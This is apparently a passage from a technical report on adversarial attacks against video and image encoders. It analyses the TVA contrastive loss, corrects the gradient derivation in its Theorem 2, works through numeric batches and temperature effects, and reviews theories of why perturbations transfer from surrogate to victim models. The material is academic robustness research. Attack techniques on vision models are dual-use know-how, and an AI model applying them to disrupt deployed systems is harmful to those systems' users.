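An attacker changes the pixels to increase the same contrastive loss. Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020) introduced such an attack in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* to train robust encoders without labels. They used one augmented copy of an image as the anchor and another as its partner, then adjusted the anchor with sign-gradient steps until the encoder confused it with a different image.

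TVA uses the clean input as the partner. Let $z_1, \dots, z_n$ be the clean embeddings in a batch and $z'_1, \dots, z'_n$ the adversarial ones. In TVA, each embedding represents a single video frame. The dot products $z_i \cdot z'_j$ form a matrix with one row for each clean embedding and one column for each adversarial embedding, with matching pairs on the diagonal.

With clean embeddings as anchors, the loss for pair $i$ compares $z_i$ with every adversarial embedding:

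$$\mathcal{L}^{(i)}_{\text{clean}} = -\log \frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z'_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(z_i\cdot z'_j/\tau)}.$$

With adversarial embeddings as anchors, it compares $z'_i$ with every clean embedding:

$$\mathcal{L}^{(i)}_{\text{adv}} = -\log \frac{\exp(z'_i\cdot z_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(z'_i\cdot z_j/\tau)}.$$

The numerators are identical, but the clean-anchor denominator sums a row of the matrix and the adversarial-anchor denominator sums a column. Each batch loss is the mean over the $n$ pairs, and TVA's bidirectional loss is the mean of the two batch losses. Lu and colleagues add this loss, with equal weights, to the L1 distance and a temporal term that rises as consecutive adversarial frames become less similar.

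### What "aligning" the pair means

TVA's update rule moves the pixels up the gradient, so the attack maximises the contrastive loss and drives the clean and adversarial versions of a frame apart. Lu and colleagues describe this loss as one that "aligns clean and adversarial features in both directions" and promotes similarity between the two versions, but that is the effect of minimising InfoNCE. The other two terms, the L1 distance and the temporal term, confirm that the attack maximises the loss, because both have to increase for the attack to work and all three terms enter the total with a plus sign. If the attack minimised the contrastive term instead, that term would oppose the L1 distance and hold each adversarial frame near its clean original.

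Other papers use "alignment" in its ordinary sense. *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?* (2026) tests an attack that raises an image's cosine similarity to a text chosen by the attacker and lowers its similarity to the true class. In *Enhancing Robust Representation in Adversarial Training* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), alignment is a goal of the defender, who wants clean and adversarial features to stay close.

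Maximising InfoNCE pushes the perturbed input away from its own instance and pulls it towards others, but descriptions often mention only the first effect. The survey *Adversarial Pretraining of Self-Supervised Deep Networks* (2022) describes the attack as a search for the most dissimilar partner. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Asymmetric InfoNCE* (Yu, Lou and colleagues, 2022) describes both effects.

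Some recent attacks write the two effects as separate terms. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction*, attack models that match images with captions. Their image objective minimises

$$\sum_{m}\cos(v', t^{+}_m) - \lambda\sum_{k}\cos(v', t^{-}_k),$$

where $v'$ is the adversarial image's embedding, the $t^{+}_m$ are the embeddings of its own captions, and the $t^{-}_k$ are those of randomly chosen captions of other images. They argue that repulsion alone moves an image away from its meaning without carrying it across a boundary into another one. The argument is plausible, because a region that contains other real inputs is one where a task head is likely to give a definite, different answer. It depends on the negatives differing from the input in a way that matters to the victim's task.

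When the victim model compares pairs, the attack also aims to pull some embeddings together. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decision Boundaries*, trained a network to produce perturbations that separate matching pairs and bring mismatched pairs together. On MarkMatch, which judges whether the same hand made two ballot marks, the perturbations reduced accuracy from 95.4 to 38.6 per cent and made mismatched pairs more similar than matching ones. They trained the network using MarkMatch's own gradients, so the result provides evidence about the objective but little about transfer to other models.

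### The theorem about unequal gradients

Theorem 2 in Lu and colleagues' paper compares the gradients of the two batch losses with respect to $\delta_i$, the perturbation of input $i$. Write $r_{ki}$ for the share of adversarial embedding $i$ in the softmax over row $k$, and $c_{ki}$ for the share of clean embedding $k$ in the softmax over column $i$:

$$r_{ki} = \frac{\exp(z_k\cdot z'_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_k\cdot z'_j/\tau)}, \qquad c_{ki} = \frac{\exp(z_k\cdot z'_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j\cdot z'_i/\tau)}.$$

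In this notation, the theorem gives

$$\nabla_{\delta_i}\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} = \frac{1}{n\tau}\,J_i^\top (r_{ii}-1)\,z_i, \qquad \nabla_{\delta_i}\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \frac{1}{n\tau}\,J_i^\top\Big(\sum_k c_{ki}z_k - z_i\Big),$$

where $J_i$ is the Jacobian of embedding $i$ with respect to its own pixels. According to these formulas, the clean-anchor loss only pushes $z'_i$ directly away from $z_i$, whereas the adversarial-anchor loss also pulls it towards the other clean embeddings. Lu and colleagues call this gradient asymmetry. They argue that a one-way loss gives biased updates that fit the surrogate, and that averaging the two directions balances them.

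### The missing terms

The proof differentiates only pair $i$'s own term of the clean-anchor loss. This omits part of the gradient, because $z'_i$ is also a negative for each of the other $n-1$ clean anchors and so appears in all their denominators. This report adds the correction that follows, which is not in Lu and colleagues' paper.

Take the loss for clean anchor $k$ and differentiate it with respect to $z'_i$. The logarithm of the denominator contributes $r_{ki}z_k/\tau$ for every $k$. The numerator contributes $-z_i/\tau$, and only when $k=i$. Adding up all $n$ anchors and dividing by $n$ gives

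$$\nabla_{z'_i}\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} = \frac{1}{n\tau}\Big(\sum_k r_{ki}z_k - z_i\Big).$$

The adversarial-anchor formula needs no such correction, because $z'_i$ appears only in its own term of that loss:

$$\nabla_{z'_i}\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \frac{1}{n\tau}\Big(\sum_k c_{ki}z_k - z_i\Big).$$

Both gradients are a weighted sum of clean embeddings, minus $z_i$. They differ only in whether the softmax runs along the rows or down the columns of the similarity matrix. Theorem 2 is correct that the gradients are unequal, but the reason given is wrong, because the clean-anchor loss also pulls $z'_i$ towards other clean embeddings.

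The omission affects the explanation but probably not the attack. Standard software differentiates the whole batch loss automatically, so an attacker who codes the loss as written gets the missing terms anyway.

### A worked batch

In this example, three inputs have two-dimensional embeddings and $\tau = 0.5$. The clean embeddings are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-1,0)$. The attack has so far moved only the first, and the adversarial embeddings are $(0.8, 0.6)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-1,0)$. The table shows the weight that each loss gives to each clean embedding in the gradient for $z'_1$.

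| Clean embedding | Dot product with $z'_1$ | Row share $r_{k1}$ | Column share $c_{k1}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1 = (1,0)$ | 0.8 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| $z_2 = (0,1)$ | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| $z_3 = (-1,0)$ | −0.8 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Total | | 1.12 | 1.00 |

Multiplying each clean embedding by its weight, adding them up and subtracting $z_1$ gives the gradients below, without the common factor $1/(n\tau)$.

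| Gradient for $z'_1$ | Value | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Clean anchors, as in Theorem 2 | (−0.19, 0) | 0.19 |
| Clean anchors, all terms | (−0.21, 0.28) | 0.35 |
| Adversarial anchors | (−0.44, 0.39) | 0.59 |

The terms missing from Theorem 2 are larger than the one it includes, and they come almost entirely from $z_2$, the wrong clean embedding nearest to $z'_1$. Without them, the angle between the clean-anchor and adversarial-anchor gradients is 42 degrees, but the full clean-anchor gradient reduces it to 12 degrees, a cosine similarity of 0.98. In this batch, the two losses therefore push the embedding in nearly the same direction and differ mainly in how strongly they push it.

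If the encoder scales its outputs to length 1, only the part of each gradient perpendicular to $z'_1$ has any effect. In two dimensions, the embedding can then move along only one line, so all three gradients would point the same way. The comparison is therefore informative for plain dot products, which Lu and colleagues' formulas use, but testing scaled embeddings requires more dimensions.

### The asymmetry that remains

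Wang and Liu (2020) showed in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* that, for any single anchor, the push on the partner is as strong as all the pulls on the negatives combined. If the anchor is adversarial, all these forces act on that one embedding. In the example, a push of 0.42 balances pulls of 0.39 and 0.02. If the anchor is clean, the forces act on $n$ different adversarial embeddings, and one of them can receive more pull than push. The first adversarial embedding in the example receives a push of 0.19 and pulls totaling 0.31.

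This leads to two differences between the losses, both derived here. One is that the clean-anchor gradient for an input depends on where the attack has moved the other inputs. Suppose $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ are the unit vectors along the three axes in three dimensions, with $\tau = 0.1$. The attack has moved $z'_1$ to $(\tfrac13, \tfrac23, \tfrac23)$, which is equally close to $z_2$ and $z_3$, and $z'_3$ to $z_1$, but has not moved $z'_2$. The adversarial anchor is pulled equally towards $z_2$ and $z_3$, with a weight of 0.49 each. The clean-anchor weights are 0.03 for $z_2$, because $z'_2$ still matches it, and almost 1.00 for $z_3$, because only $z'_1$ is near it. The cosine similarity between the two gradients falls to 0.88.

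The two losses also respond differently when a perturbation adds the same vector $u$ to every adversarial embedding. For clean anchor $k$, every candidate's dot product changes by $z_k \cdot u$, and a softmax doesn't change when all its inputs change by the same amount. The clean-anchor loss therefore stays the same however long $u$ is. The adversarial-anchor loss generally changes, because the dot product with $u$ can differ between clean embeddings. In the two-dimensional batch, the three clean-anchor gradients add up to zero, while the three adversarial-anchor gradients add up to $(-0.29, 0.30)$.

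This is a better reason to use both directions than Theorem 2. If a batch contains frames from only one video, a perturbation could shift the whole video towards another action without raising the clean-anchor loss. The argument holds exactly for plain dot products and only roughly for embeddings of length 1. It also matters less in TVA, whose L1 term rewards shared movements. Lu and colleagues report that their bidirectional loss was more damaging than the clean-anchor loss alone, but we can't tell from that result which property of the gradients was responsible.

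### Frames that share pixels

Theorem 2 assumes that $\delta_i$ affects only $z'_i$. This is true of separate videos in a batch, provided that the encoder processes each one independently, but generally not of frames within a video. A video encoder such as VideoMAE combines information across frames, so changing one frame's pixels can alter the embeddings of several. Let $J_{it}$ be the Jacobian of embedding $i$ with respect to the pixels of frame $t$, and $g_i$ the gradient of the loss with respect to $z'_i$. Then the gradient for the pixels of frame $t$ is

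$$\nabla_{\delta_t}\mathcal{L} = \sum_i J_{it}^\top g_i.$$

The extra terms apply to both losses, and they can cancel. Suppose a batch consists of two neighbouring frames with embeddings of equal length, and the attack has not yet begun. The loss pulls the two embeddings towards each other with equal strength. If a pixel moves both embeddings in the same way, the two contributions to its gradient cancel, so the attack can progress only through pixels that affect the frames differently. Contrasting frames with those of other videos reduces this problem, because both neighbours can then move towards the same distant frame.

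### The first step from a clean input

At zero perturbation, $z'_i = z_i$ for every input, and the distance losses have no usable gradient. The contrastive gradients can still be nonzero because the other clean embeddings pull on $z'_i$. In the worked batch, the full gradients for the first embedding at this point are $(-0.15, 0.11)$ with clean anchors and $(-0.15, 0.12)$ with adversarial anchors.

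When embeddings have length 1, this depends on the missing terms. The part of each gradient along $z_1$ then has no effect, which leaves $(0, 0.11)$ and $(0, 0.12)$. Theorem 2's version of the clean-anchor gradient, $(-0.13, 0)$, lies entirely along $z_1$, so nothing remains of it. This is because a pair's own term depends on $z'_i$ only through its similarity to $z_i$, which is at its maximum at the start. The first step under the clean-anchor loss therefore comes from the other anchors.

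The gradient can still be zero in some cases. With a batch of one, the partner's share is always 1, so the loss is always 0. In the worked batch, the second embedding starts midway between the other two, whose sideways pulls cancel, so with embeddings of length 1 its gradient is also zero. An attacker who uses InfoNCE alone therefore still benefits from starting with a little random noise. Kim, Tack and Hwang's attack instead avoids this problem by using a separately augmented copy as the partner, which rarely has the same embedding as the anchor.

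### Temperature changes direction as well as strength

*Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022) separates the gradient for an anchor into a strength and a direction. Applied to an adversarial anchor, its formula is

$$\nabla_{z'_i}\mathcal{L}^{(i)}_{\text{adv}} = \frac{1-c_{ii}}{\tau}\Big(\sum_{k\ne i}\hat c_{ki}\,z_k - z_i\Big), \qquad \hat c_{ki} = \frac{c_{ki}}{1-c_{ii}}.$$

The weights $\hat c_{ki}$ sum to 1, so the bracket points from the input's own clean embedding to a weighted average of the negatives. The temperature $\tau$ controls the weighting. Wang and Liu showed that as $\tau$ falls, the weights concentrate on hard negatives, the ones most similar to the anchor. As $\tau$ grows without limit, the weights become equal and the loss approaches a simple sum of similarities, the same kind of objective that Li and colleagues use.

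Most published training temperatures lie between 0.07 and 0.5, according to Kim and Kim's survey of earlier work. Lu and colleagues fix $\tau$ at 0.01 for action detection and lower it from 0.1 to 0.005 during the attack for their other tasks. They think low temperatures help by emphasizing hard negatives, which they expect to make perturbations more transferable.

For video frames, the hardest negative is often the next frame. Suppose a frame's clean embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.95 to a neighbouring frame and 0.5 to a frame from another video. With only these two negatives, the formula gives the following values at the start of the attack.

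| Temperature | Strength $(1-c_{ii})/\tau$ | Share of the pull towards the neighbour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 61 |
| 0.1 | 3.80 | 98.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.67 | over 99.99 |
| 0.005 | 0.01 | over 99.99 |

At a temperature of 0.01, the other video has almost no influence on the attack's direction. The attack moves the frame towards a neighbour that probably shows the same action, which may not change a detector's output. Wang and Liu describe a corresponding problem in training, where a very low temperature pushes inputs with similar content apart and damages the structure that later tasks need. They also note that the loss does not account for meaning, so swapping the embeddings of a related and an unrelated input leaves it unchanged. The formal definition of InfoNCE assumes that negatives are independent, but neighbouring frames are not.

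The concern is a prediction from the formula, but Lu and colleagues' temperature tests favour low values. One possible reason is that the neighbour dominates only while the adversarial embedding is near both frames. The push from the clean frame also continues, so many small steps may together carry the embedding past its neighbours.

### Saturation at the start of the attack

The strength in the table is greatest at an intermediate temperature. Lowering $\tau$ increases the factor $1/\tau$, but it also brings the partner's share $c_{ii}$ closer to 1, and the second effect eventually wins. Kim and Kim analysed this vanishing gradient for training. If all $N-1$ negatives have the same similarity to the anchor, and the partner's similarity is higher by $h$, the strength is

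$$\frac{1-c_{ii}}{\tau} = \frac{1}{\tau}\cdot\frac{N-1}{N-1+e^{h/\tau}}.$$

In training, the gradient is strong at first because the pairs are poorly matched, and it fades as the encoder learns. An attack reverses this order, since it starts from perfectly matched pairs, where the gradient is weakest, and the gradient grows as the attack succeeds. A larger batch strengthens the gradient at the start of an attack. With $h = 1$ and $\tau = 0.1$, the strength is 0.0005 for one negative and 0.43 for 999.

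Wang and Liu derived the limiting case. As $\tau$ approaches 0, the loss approaches

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\max(s_{\max} - s_{ii},\, 0),$$

where $s_{ii}$ is the similarity to the partner and $s_{\max}$ the highest similarity to any negative. An attacker starts on the flat part of this function. The loss begins to rise only after some wrong candidate has become more similar than the right one, so the gradient gives no help in getting there.

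Lu and colleagues start with a high temperature and lower it, which is a sensible response to this problem whether or not it was their reason for doing so. The high temperature provides a gradient at the start. By the time the temperature is low, a successful attack has already narrowed the gap in similarity between the partner and the nearest negative.

The length of the embeddings matters here as much as the temperature. If the 768 coordinates of a VideoMAE embedding each had a size of about 1, the embedding's dot product with itself would be about 768, and dividing by a temperature of 0.01 would give 76,800. Only candidates whose similarity was within a tiny fraction of the highest could then receive any weight. A temperature of 0.01 is reasonable for embeddings of length 1, but for long embeddings it is close to Wang and Liu's limit.

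Very small gradients are also prone to rounding errors. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks that raise a classifier's cross-entropy, which uses the same softmax. When the classifier is confident, the useful part of the gradient contains the factor $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. This factor can become so small that rounding distorts it or turns it into zero, which makes the model appear more robust than it is. The paper's remedy is to divide the classifier's scores by the current gap between the two highest scores and multiply them by a constant chosen to minimise the error. This made the attacks stronger in tests on three small image datasets.

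The analysis also applies to InfoNCE, where $1/\tau$ scales the scores. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers just below 1 are precise to about one part in ten million. At $\tau = 0.01$, a partner that leads a single negative by 0.2 in similarity has a share only two parts in a billion below 1, so the computer stores it as exactly 1. The equivalent of Yu, Xu and colleagues' remedy would be to set the temperature in proportion to the partner's current lead over the nearest negative.

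### What sign updates remove

I-FGSM uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so a weak gradient moves a pixel as far as a strong one. The common factor $1/(n\tau)$ therefore has no effect when InfoNCE is the only loss, and neither does the difference in length between the two gradients in the worked batch. If the two embedding coordinates were pixels, the full clean-anchor gradient and the adversarial-anchor gradient would both decrease the first pixel and increase the second. Theorem 2's version would leave the second pixel unchanged.

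In a real encoder, the Jacobian spreads each embedding gradient over many pixels. If the pixels' effects pointed in random directions in embedding space, the share of pixels on which two gradients disagreed in sign would equal the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. This share would be 6.5 per cent for the two full gradients in the worked batch, and 23 per cent if Theorem 2's version replaced the full clean-anchor gradient. Real Jacobians are far from random, so these figures only indicate scale. They suggest that two one-way attacks can start out almost identical and still separate over many steps, because each follows the gradient at its current point.

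Taking the sign of the gradient does not correct rounding errors in it. A pixel whose gradient is mostly rounding error still moves by a full step, possibly in the wrong direction.

A gradient's strength also matters when several gradients are added before the sign is taken. This happens within a video, where one frame's pixels affect several embeddings and those with saturated losses contribute little. It also happens in TVA's total loss. For each frame, the L1 term contributes $\mathrm{sign}(d)$, which has a length of about 28 in 768 dimensions. With embeddings of length 1, the adversarial-anchor term contributes a vector of length at most $2/(n\tau)$, or 2 for a batch of 100 frames at a temperature of 0.01. Changing the temperature or batch size therefore implicitly changes the contrastive term's weight relative to the L1 term, as well as the choice of negatives.

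### Deliberate asymmetry in adversarial training

Defenders who train encoders on adversarial inputs also use the term "asymmetric contrastive loss", but in a different sense. The encoder's weights change during training, so both the clean and the adversarial embedding of an input can move. Standard adversarial contrastive training pulls the two together. Yu, Lou and colleagues object that a successful attack has placed the adversarial embedding near that of another input. Pulling the clean embedding towards it can therefore bring together two inputs that the same loss pushes apart, a conflict they call identity confusion.

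Their solution, A-InfoNCE, controls how far each side moves. It replaces the similarity between a clean embedding $z_i$ and its adversarial partner $z'_i$ with

$$\alpha\,\overline{\mathrm{sim}}(z_i, z'_i) + (1-\alpha)\,\overline{\mathrm{sim}}(z'_i, z_i),$$

where the bar means that the gradient reaches only the first embedding and treats the second as a constant. At $\alpha = 0.5$ both sides move equally, and at $\alpha = 0$ only the adversarial one moves. Yu, Lou and colleagues found that any value below 0.5 improved on equal treatment to a reasonable degree. They also tried raising $\alpha$ towards 0.5 during training, as the distance between the two embeddings shrank. A second version of their method treats adversarial inputs as hard negatives for other inputs and gives more weight to the pairs that are most similar.

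Zhou, Wang and colleagues apply one-sided gradients to negatives instead of partners. They found that pushing a clean example away from an example of another class can drive it into a third, wrong class, so their loss mostly moves the negative example. The loss applies only when the model predicts the same class for both examples.

An attacker cannot make this choice because the encoder is fixed. The clean embeddings are constants and only the adversarial embeddings can move, which corresponds to $\alpha = 0$ whichever side serves as the anchor. Using both kinds of anchor in TVA changes the weights on the clean embeddings, but the clean embeddings still cannot move.

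## Why a perturbation can fit its surrogate and miss its victim

The attacker computes every gradient on the surrogate, but the harm depends on how the victim responds to the same change in pixels. The simplest theory of transfer therefore compares the two models' gradients.

### Gradient alignment

Suppose an attacker uses labels, and let $g_s$ and $g_v$ be the gradients of the surrogate's and the victim's losses with respect to the pixels. A small perturbation raises the victim's loss by about $g_v\cdot\delta$. Under an L2 budget, the best choice on the surrogate is $\delta = \epsilon\, g_s/\lVert g_s\rVert_2$, which gives

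$$g_v\cdot\delta = \epsilon\,\lVert g_v\rVert_2\,\cos(g_s, g_v).$$

An attacker with access to the victim would achieve $\epsilon\lVert g_v\rVert_2$, so the cosine is the share of the white-box effect that transfers. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) derived this result and also linked transfer to the size of the victim's gradient and to how much the surrogate's loss varies with its training data.

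*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) tested how gradient size relates to transfer. The commercial vision services under study did not provide gradients, so the researchers simulated the attack with local models, using several architectures and nine attack methods. Adversarial examples with larger gradients on the victim tended to transfer better, whichever method produced them.

I-FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient component, so its success depends on how much of the victim's gradient, weighted by magnitude, has the same sign as the surrogate's. If the signs match on 55 per cent of that weight and differ on 45 per cent, a tenth of the white-box effect transfers. Even this would be far above chance, because two random directions in the 150,528 pixel values of a 224-by-224 image typically have a cosine of only about 0.003 in magnitude. A cosine of 0.1 between the two models' gradients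 would mean that the models share a good deal of sensitivity.

Alignment can also change as an attack proceeds. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* tracked the gradients of tens of surrogate-victim pairs during I-FGSM and found that a pair's gradients could become less and less alike after the first few iterations.

### A direction that works on only one model

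The theory for an embedding attack has to be written in terms of displacements, because the distance losses have no usable gradient at the clean image. Let $J_s$ and $J_v$ be the Jacobians of the surrogate's and the victim's encoders. For small perturbations, the squared L2 attack finds the $\delta$ that maximises $\lVert J_s\delta\rVert_2$. The perturbation transfers if $\lVert J_v\delta\rVert_2$ is also large.

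For example, a surrogate might have $J_s = \mathrm{diag}(3, 2)$ and a victim $J_v = \mathrm{diag}(0.5, 2)$, with an L2 budget of 1. Using the whole budget on the first pixel moves the surrogate's embedding by 3 and the victim's by 0.5. Using it on the second pixel moves both by 2. The attacker sees only the surrogate, so they choose the first pixel and move the victim's embedding a quarter as far as they could have.

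The table follows the attack from the starting perturbation $(0.6, 0.8)$. The last column is the cosine between the two models' gradients at each point.

| Power iterations | Surrogate moves by | Victim moves by | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.41 | 1.63 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 2.77 | 1.11 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 2.95 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 2.99 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Limit | 3.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Each iteration strengthens the attack on the surrogate and weakens it on the victim, at least as measured by displacement. The earlier example of a head that ignored one coordinate was similar, but there the surrogate was the victim's own encoder. Measuring the victim's embedding distinguishes the two cases. With a shared encoder, the embedding keeps moving further while the output barely changes, whereas with different encoders, as here, the embedding itself moves less.

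The gradient cosine is misleading at the end of this attack. It reaches 1 because only the first pixel has changed, so both gradients point along that pixel. Yet no other perturbation of the same length moves the victim's embedding less. The gradient of a squared distance depends on the current perturbation, so high alignment late in an embedding attack doesn't mean that the perturbation's direction is a good one.

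The example again depends on the pixels sharing an L2 budget. Under a per-pixel budget of 1, the same conflict arises with

$$J_s = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 3 \\ 2 & -2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_v = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 2 & -2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Raising both pixels moves the surrogate by 6 and the victim by 1, while raising one and lowering the other moves both models by 4.

### The deviation caused by fine-tuning

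Xia and colleagues used the chain rule to describe this mismatch for models fine-tuned from SAM. Lu and colleagues restated the result for video encoders in their Theorem 1 and added the case of a frozen encoder with a new head.

Divide the encoder into $m$ blocks. Let $A_i$ be the Jacobian of block $i$ in the public encoder, and $B_i$ the change that fine-tuning makes to it. Let $q$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding. Backpropagation multiplies $q$ by the Jacobian of each block in turn, so the pixel gradients are

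$$g_s = (A_m\cdots A_1)^\top q, \qquad g_v = \big((A_m+B_m)\cdots(A_1+B_1)\big)^\top q,$$

and the deviation is

$$g_v - g_s = \big((A_m+B_m)\cdots(A_1+B_1) - A_m\cdots A_1\big)^\top q.$$

For two blocks, the difference in the brackets is $A_2B_1 + B_2A_1 + B_2B_1$. In the first term, the change to the first block passes through the second block. In the second term, the change to the second block acts on the output of the first, and in the third, the two changes combine. Each additional block roughly doubles the number of terms, so an encoder with twelve blocks has 4,095.

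For a frozen encoder with Jacobian $J$, suppose training changes the head's Jacobian from $G$ to $G + \Delta G$, and let $q$ now be the gradient at the head's output. The deviation is then

$$g_v - g_s = J^\top(\Delta G)^\top q.$$

Both formulas simplify the attack. In practice, the surrogate processes the image with its own weights, so its intermediate features and its loss gradient differ from the victim's. The proofs for fine-tuned encoders evaluate both gradients at the victim's features and with the victim's loss gradient. If $q_s$ and $q_v$ are the two models' own loss gradients, the full difference is

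$$g_v - g_s = (J_v - J_s)^\top q_v + J_s^\top(q_v - q_s).$$

The published formula has no counterpart to the second term.

The head-only formula compares the victim's head with an original head on the surrogate, but an attack on VideoMAE's embeddings doesn't use a head. If the encoder is frozen, the only remaining risk is that the victim's head is insensitive to the movement.

### How large the deviation can be

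Neither result limits the size of the deviation, which could be negligible or large enough to reverse the gradient. Xia and colleagues' measurements show how much it can vary. Their MI-FGSM perturbations moved SAM's own embeddings much further than those of models fine-tuned for CT scans or shadows, but only slightly further than those of a model fine-tuned to find camouflaged objects in natural photographs. The same formula applies to all three fine-tuned models, so it can't predict which of them an attack will disrupt.

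A simple guarantee is available for small perturbations. Suppose fine-tuning changes the encoder's Jacobian by at most $\eta$, meaning that $\lVert (J_v - J_s)\delta\rVert_2 \le \eta\lVert\delta\rVert_2$ for every $\delta$. The triangle inequality then gives

$$\lVert J_v\delta\rVert_2 \ge \lVert J_s\delta\rVert_2 - \eta\lVert\delta\rVert_2.$$

The surrogate's best perturbation moves the victim's embedding by at least $\epsilon(\sigma_1 - \eta)$, where $\sigma_1$ is the surrogate's largest singular value. Some displacement therefore transfers whenever $\eta$ is smaller than $\sigma_1$. In the two-pixel example, $\sigma_1$ is 3 and $\eta$ is 2.5, and the victim's embedding moves by 0.5, the minimum the bound allows.

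This guarantee can weaken quickly with depth. If each block's Jacobian has norm at most $a$ and fine-tuning changes each Jacobian by at most $b$, then $\eta$ can be as large as $(a+b)^m - a^m$. With twelve blocks, $\eta$ can reach 13 per cent of $a^m$ when $b$ is 1 per cent of $a$, and 80 per cent when $b$ is 5 per cent of $a$. These are worst cases in which all the changes reinforce one another.

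Xia and colleagues responded to the mismatch by treating the unknown changes as random. Their gradient robust loss multiplies the displacements at intermediate blocks by Gaussian noise and adds them to the displacement of the final embedding. They want a perturbation that doesn't depend too closely on SAM's exact gradients. Their formula produces one only if fine-tuning acts like random noise on each block's gradient, which they assume.

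Lu and colleagues propose their contrastive loss as a remedy, but Theorem 1 gives no reason to prefer one loss over another. The loss affects the deviation only through $q$, and the same difference between Jacobians multiplies $q$ whichever loss is used. A contrastive loss would reduce the deviation if it happened to produce a $q$ that made this product small, but the attacker computes the loss from the surrogate alone, which contains no information about what fine-tuning changed.

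In the two-pixel example, a contrastive attack's success depends on the other inputs in the batch. If their clean embeddings pull the adversarial embedding along its second coordinate, the attacker changes the second pixel and moves both models' embeddings by 2. If they pull it along the first coordinate, the attacker changes the first pixel and the victim's embedding moves by only 0.5. Only experiments can show whether the contrastive loss has a general advantage.

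### Surrogates as samples from a population

Another theory develops the comparison between making a perturbation and training a model. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, treat the surrogates as a sample of $K$ models from one population and the victims as members of another. They use a loss that is low when the attack succeeds. For an adversarial example $x'$, let $\hat R_S$ be the average loss over the $K$ surrogates, $R_S$ the average over the whole surrogate population, and $R_T$ the average over the victims. Then

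$$R_T(x') = R_S(x') + \big(R_T(x') - R_S(x')\big).$$

Standard learning theory can bound $R_S$ from the sample, but its usual bounds don't account for the difference in brackets, which arises because the two populations differ. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a ResNet-50 surrogate and a vision transformer victim, which differ in architecture and training method even if both learned from the same images.

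Their combined bound is

$$R_T(x') \le \max_{\lVert e\rVert_2\le\rho}\hat R_S(x'+e) + \frac{1}{c_1}D + c_2 r + C_K.$$

The maximum is the worst average loss within a distance $\rho$ of the adversarial example. It is low only if the attack succeeds throughout that neighbourhood, so it favours flat regions of the loss. $D$ measures how differently the two populations respond to adversarial examples whose average surrogate loss is at most $r$, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants that trade one term against the other. The last term, $C_K$, accounts for the limited number of surrogates. For $d$ pixel values and a bound that holds with probability $1-\beta$, it is

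$$C_K = \sqrt{\frac{\frac{d}{2}\log\!\Big(1+\frac{\epsilon^2}{\rho^2}\big(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{\log K}{d}}\big)^2\Big) + \log\frac{K}{\beta} + \text{smaller terms}}{2(K-1)}}.$$

With one surrogate, the denominator is zero and the bound is infinite. This applies to most attacks on open encoders, because they use a single public encoder. Adding surrogates lowers the bound only slowly when the neighbourhood is small. For a 224-by-224 colour image with $\rho = \epsilon$, the term stays above 1 until the attacker has about 26,000 surrogates, and a bound above 1 is useless for a loss that never exceeds 1. A larger $\rho$ reduces the term but makes the maximum harder to keep low. If $\rho$ is large enough, the neighbourhood includes the clean image, on which the attack fails by definition.

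The population difference $D$ is a further difficulty because the attacker doesn't know the victims. In the simplest version of the bound, $D$ is the largest difference between the average victim loss and the average surrogate loss, over all adversarial examples that fool the surrogates well enough. With $c_1 = 1$, the bound then means only that one example's transfer gap cannot exceed the largest gap. It shows that an attacker would need to control $D$ but provides no way to measure it.

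Zheng and colleagues use $D$ to guide their choice of surrogates, and recommend variety both between and within groups of models. To give the groups different weaknesses, they combine convolutional networks with transformer-like ones and include normally and adversarially trained versions of each. To vary the models within a group, they save several sets of weights from each training run. This is a reasonable way to cover more possible victims, but the theorem can't guarantee that it reduces $D$ for a victim the attacker has never seen.

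Adding surrogates can fail even when one of them is identical to the victim, as the two-pixel example shows. Suppose the attacker maximises the average squared displacement over $\mathrm{diag}(3,2)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(0.5,2)$. The first pixel scores $(9+0.25)/2 = 4.63$ and the second scores $(4+4)/2 = 4$, so the attack still chooses the first, because the model with the larger gain dominates the average. With unsquared distances, the scores are 1.75 and 2, and the second pixel is better. Squared and unsquared distances can therefore lead to different attacks on several surrogates, even though they produce identical sign updates on one.

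Zheng and colleagues' theory concerns classifiers and labels. A similar argument should work for an embedding attack with a bounded loss, such as $(1+c)/2$, where $c$ is the cosine similarity between the clean and adversarial embeddings. The bound would then apply to how far the victim's embedding moves, not to whether the victim's answer changes.

### Flatness and its limits

The usual argument for flatness is that the victim's loss surface resembles the surrogate's but is slightly shifted. An adversarial example on a narrow peak of the surrogate's loss may miss the victim's corresponding peak, while one on a broad plateau is more likely to succeed on both models.

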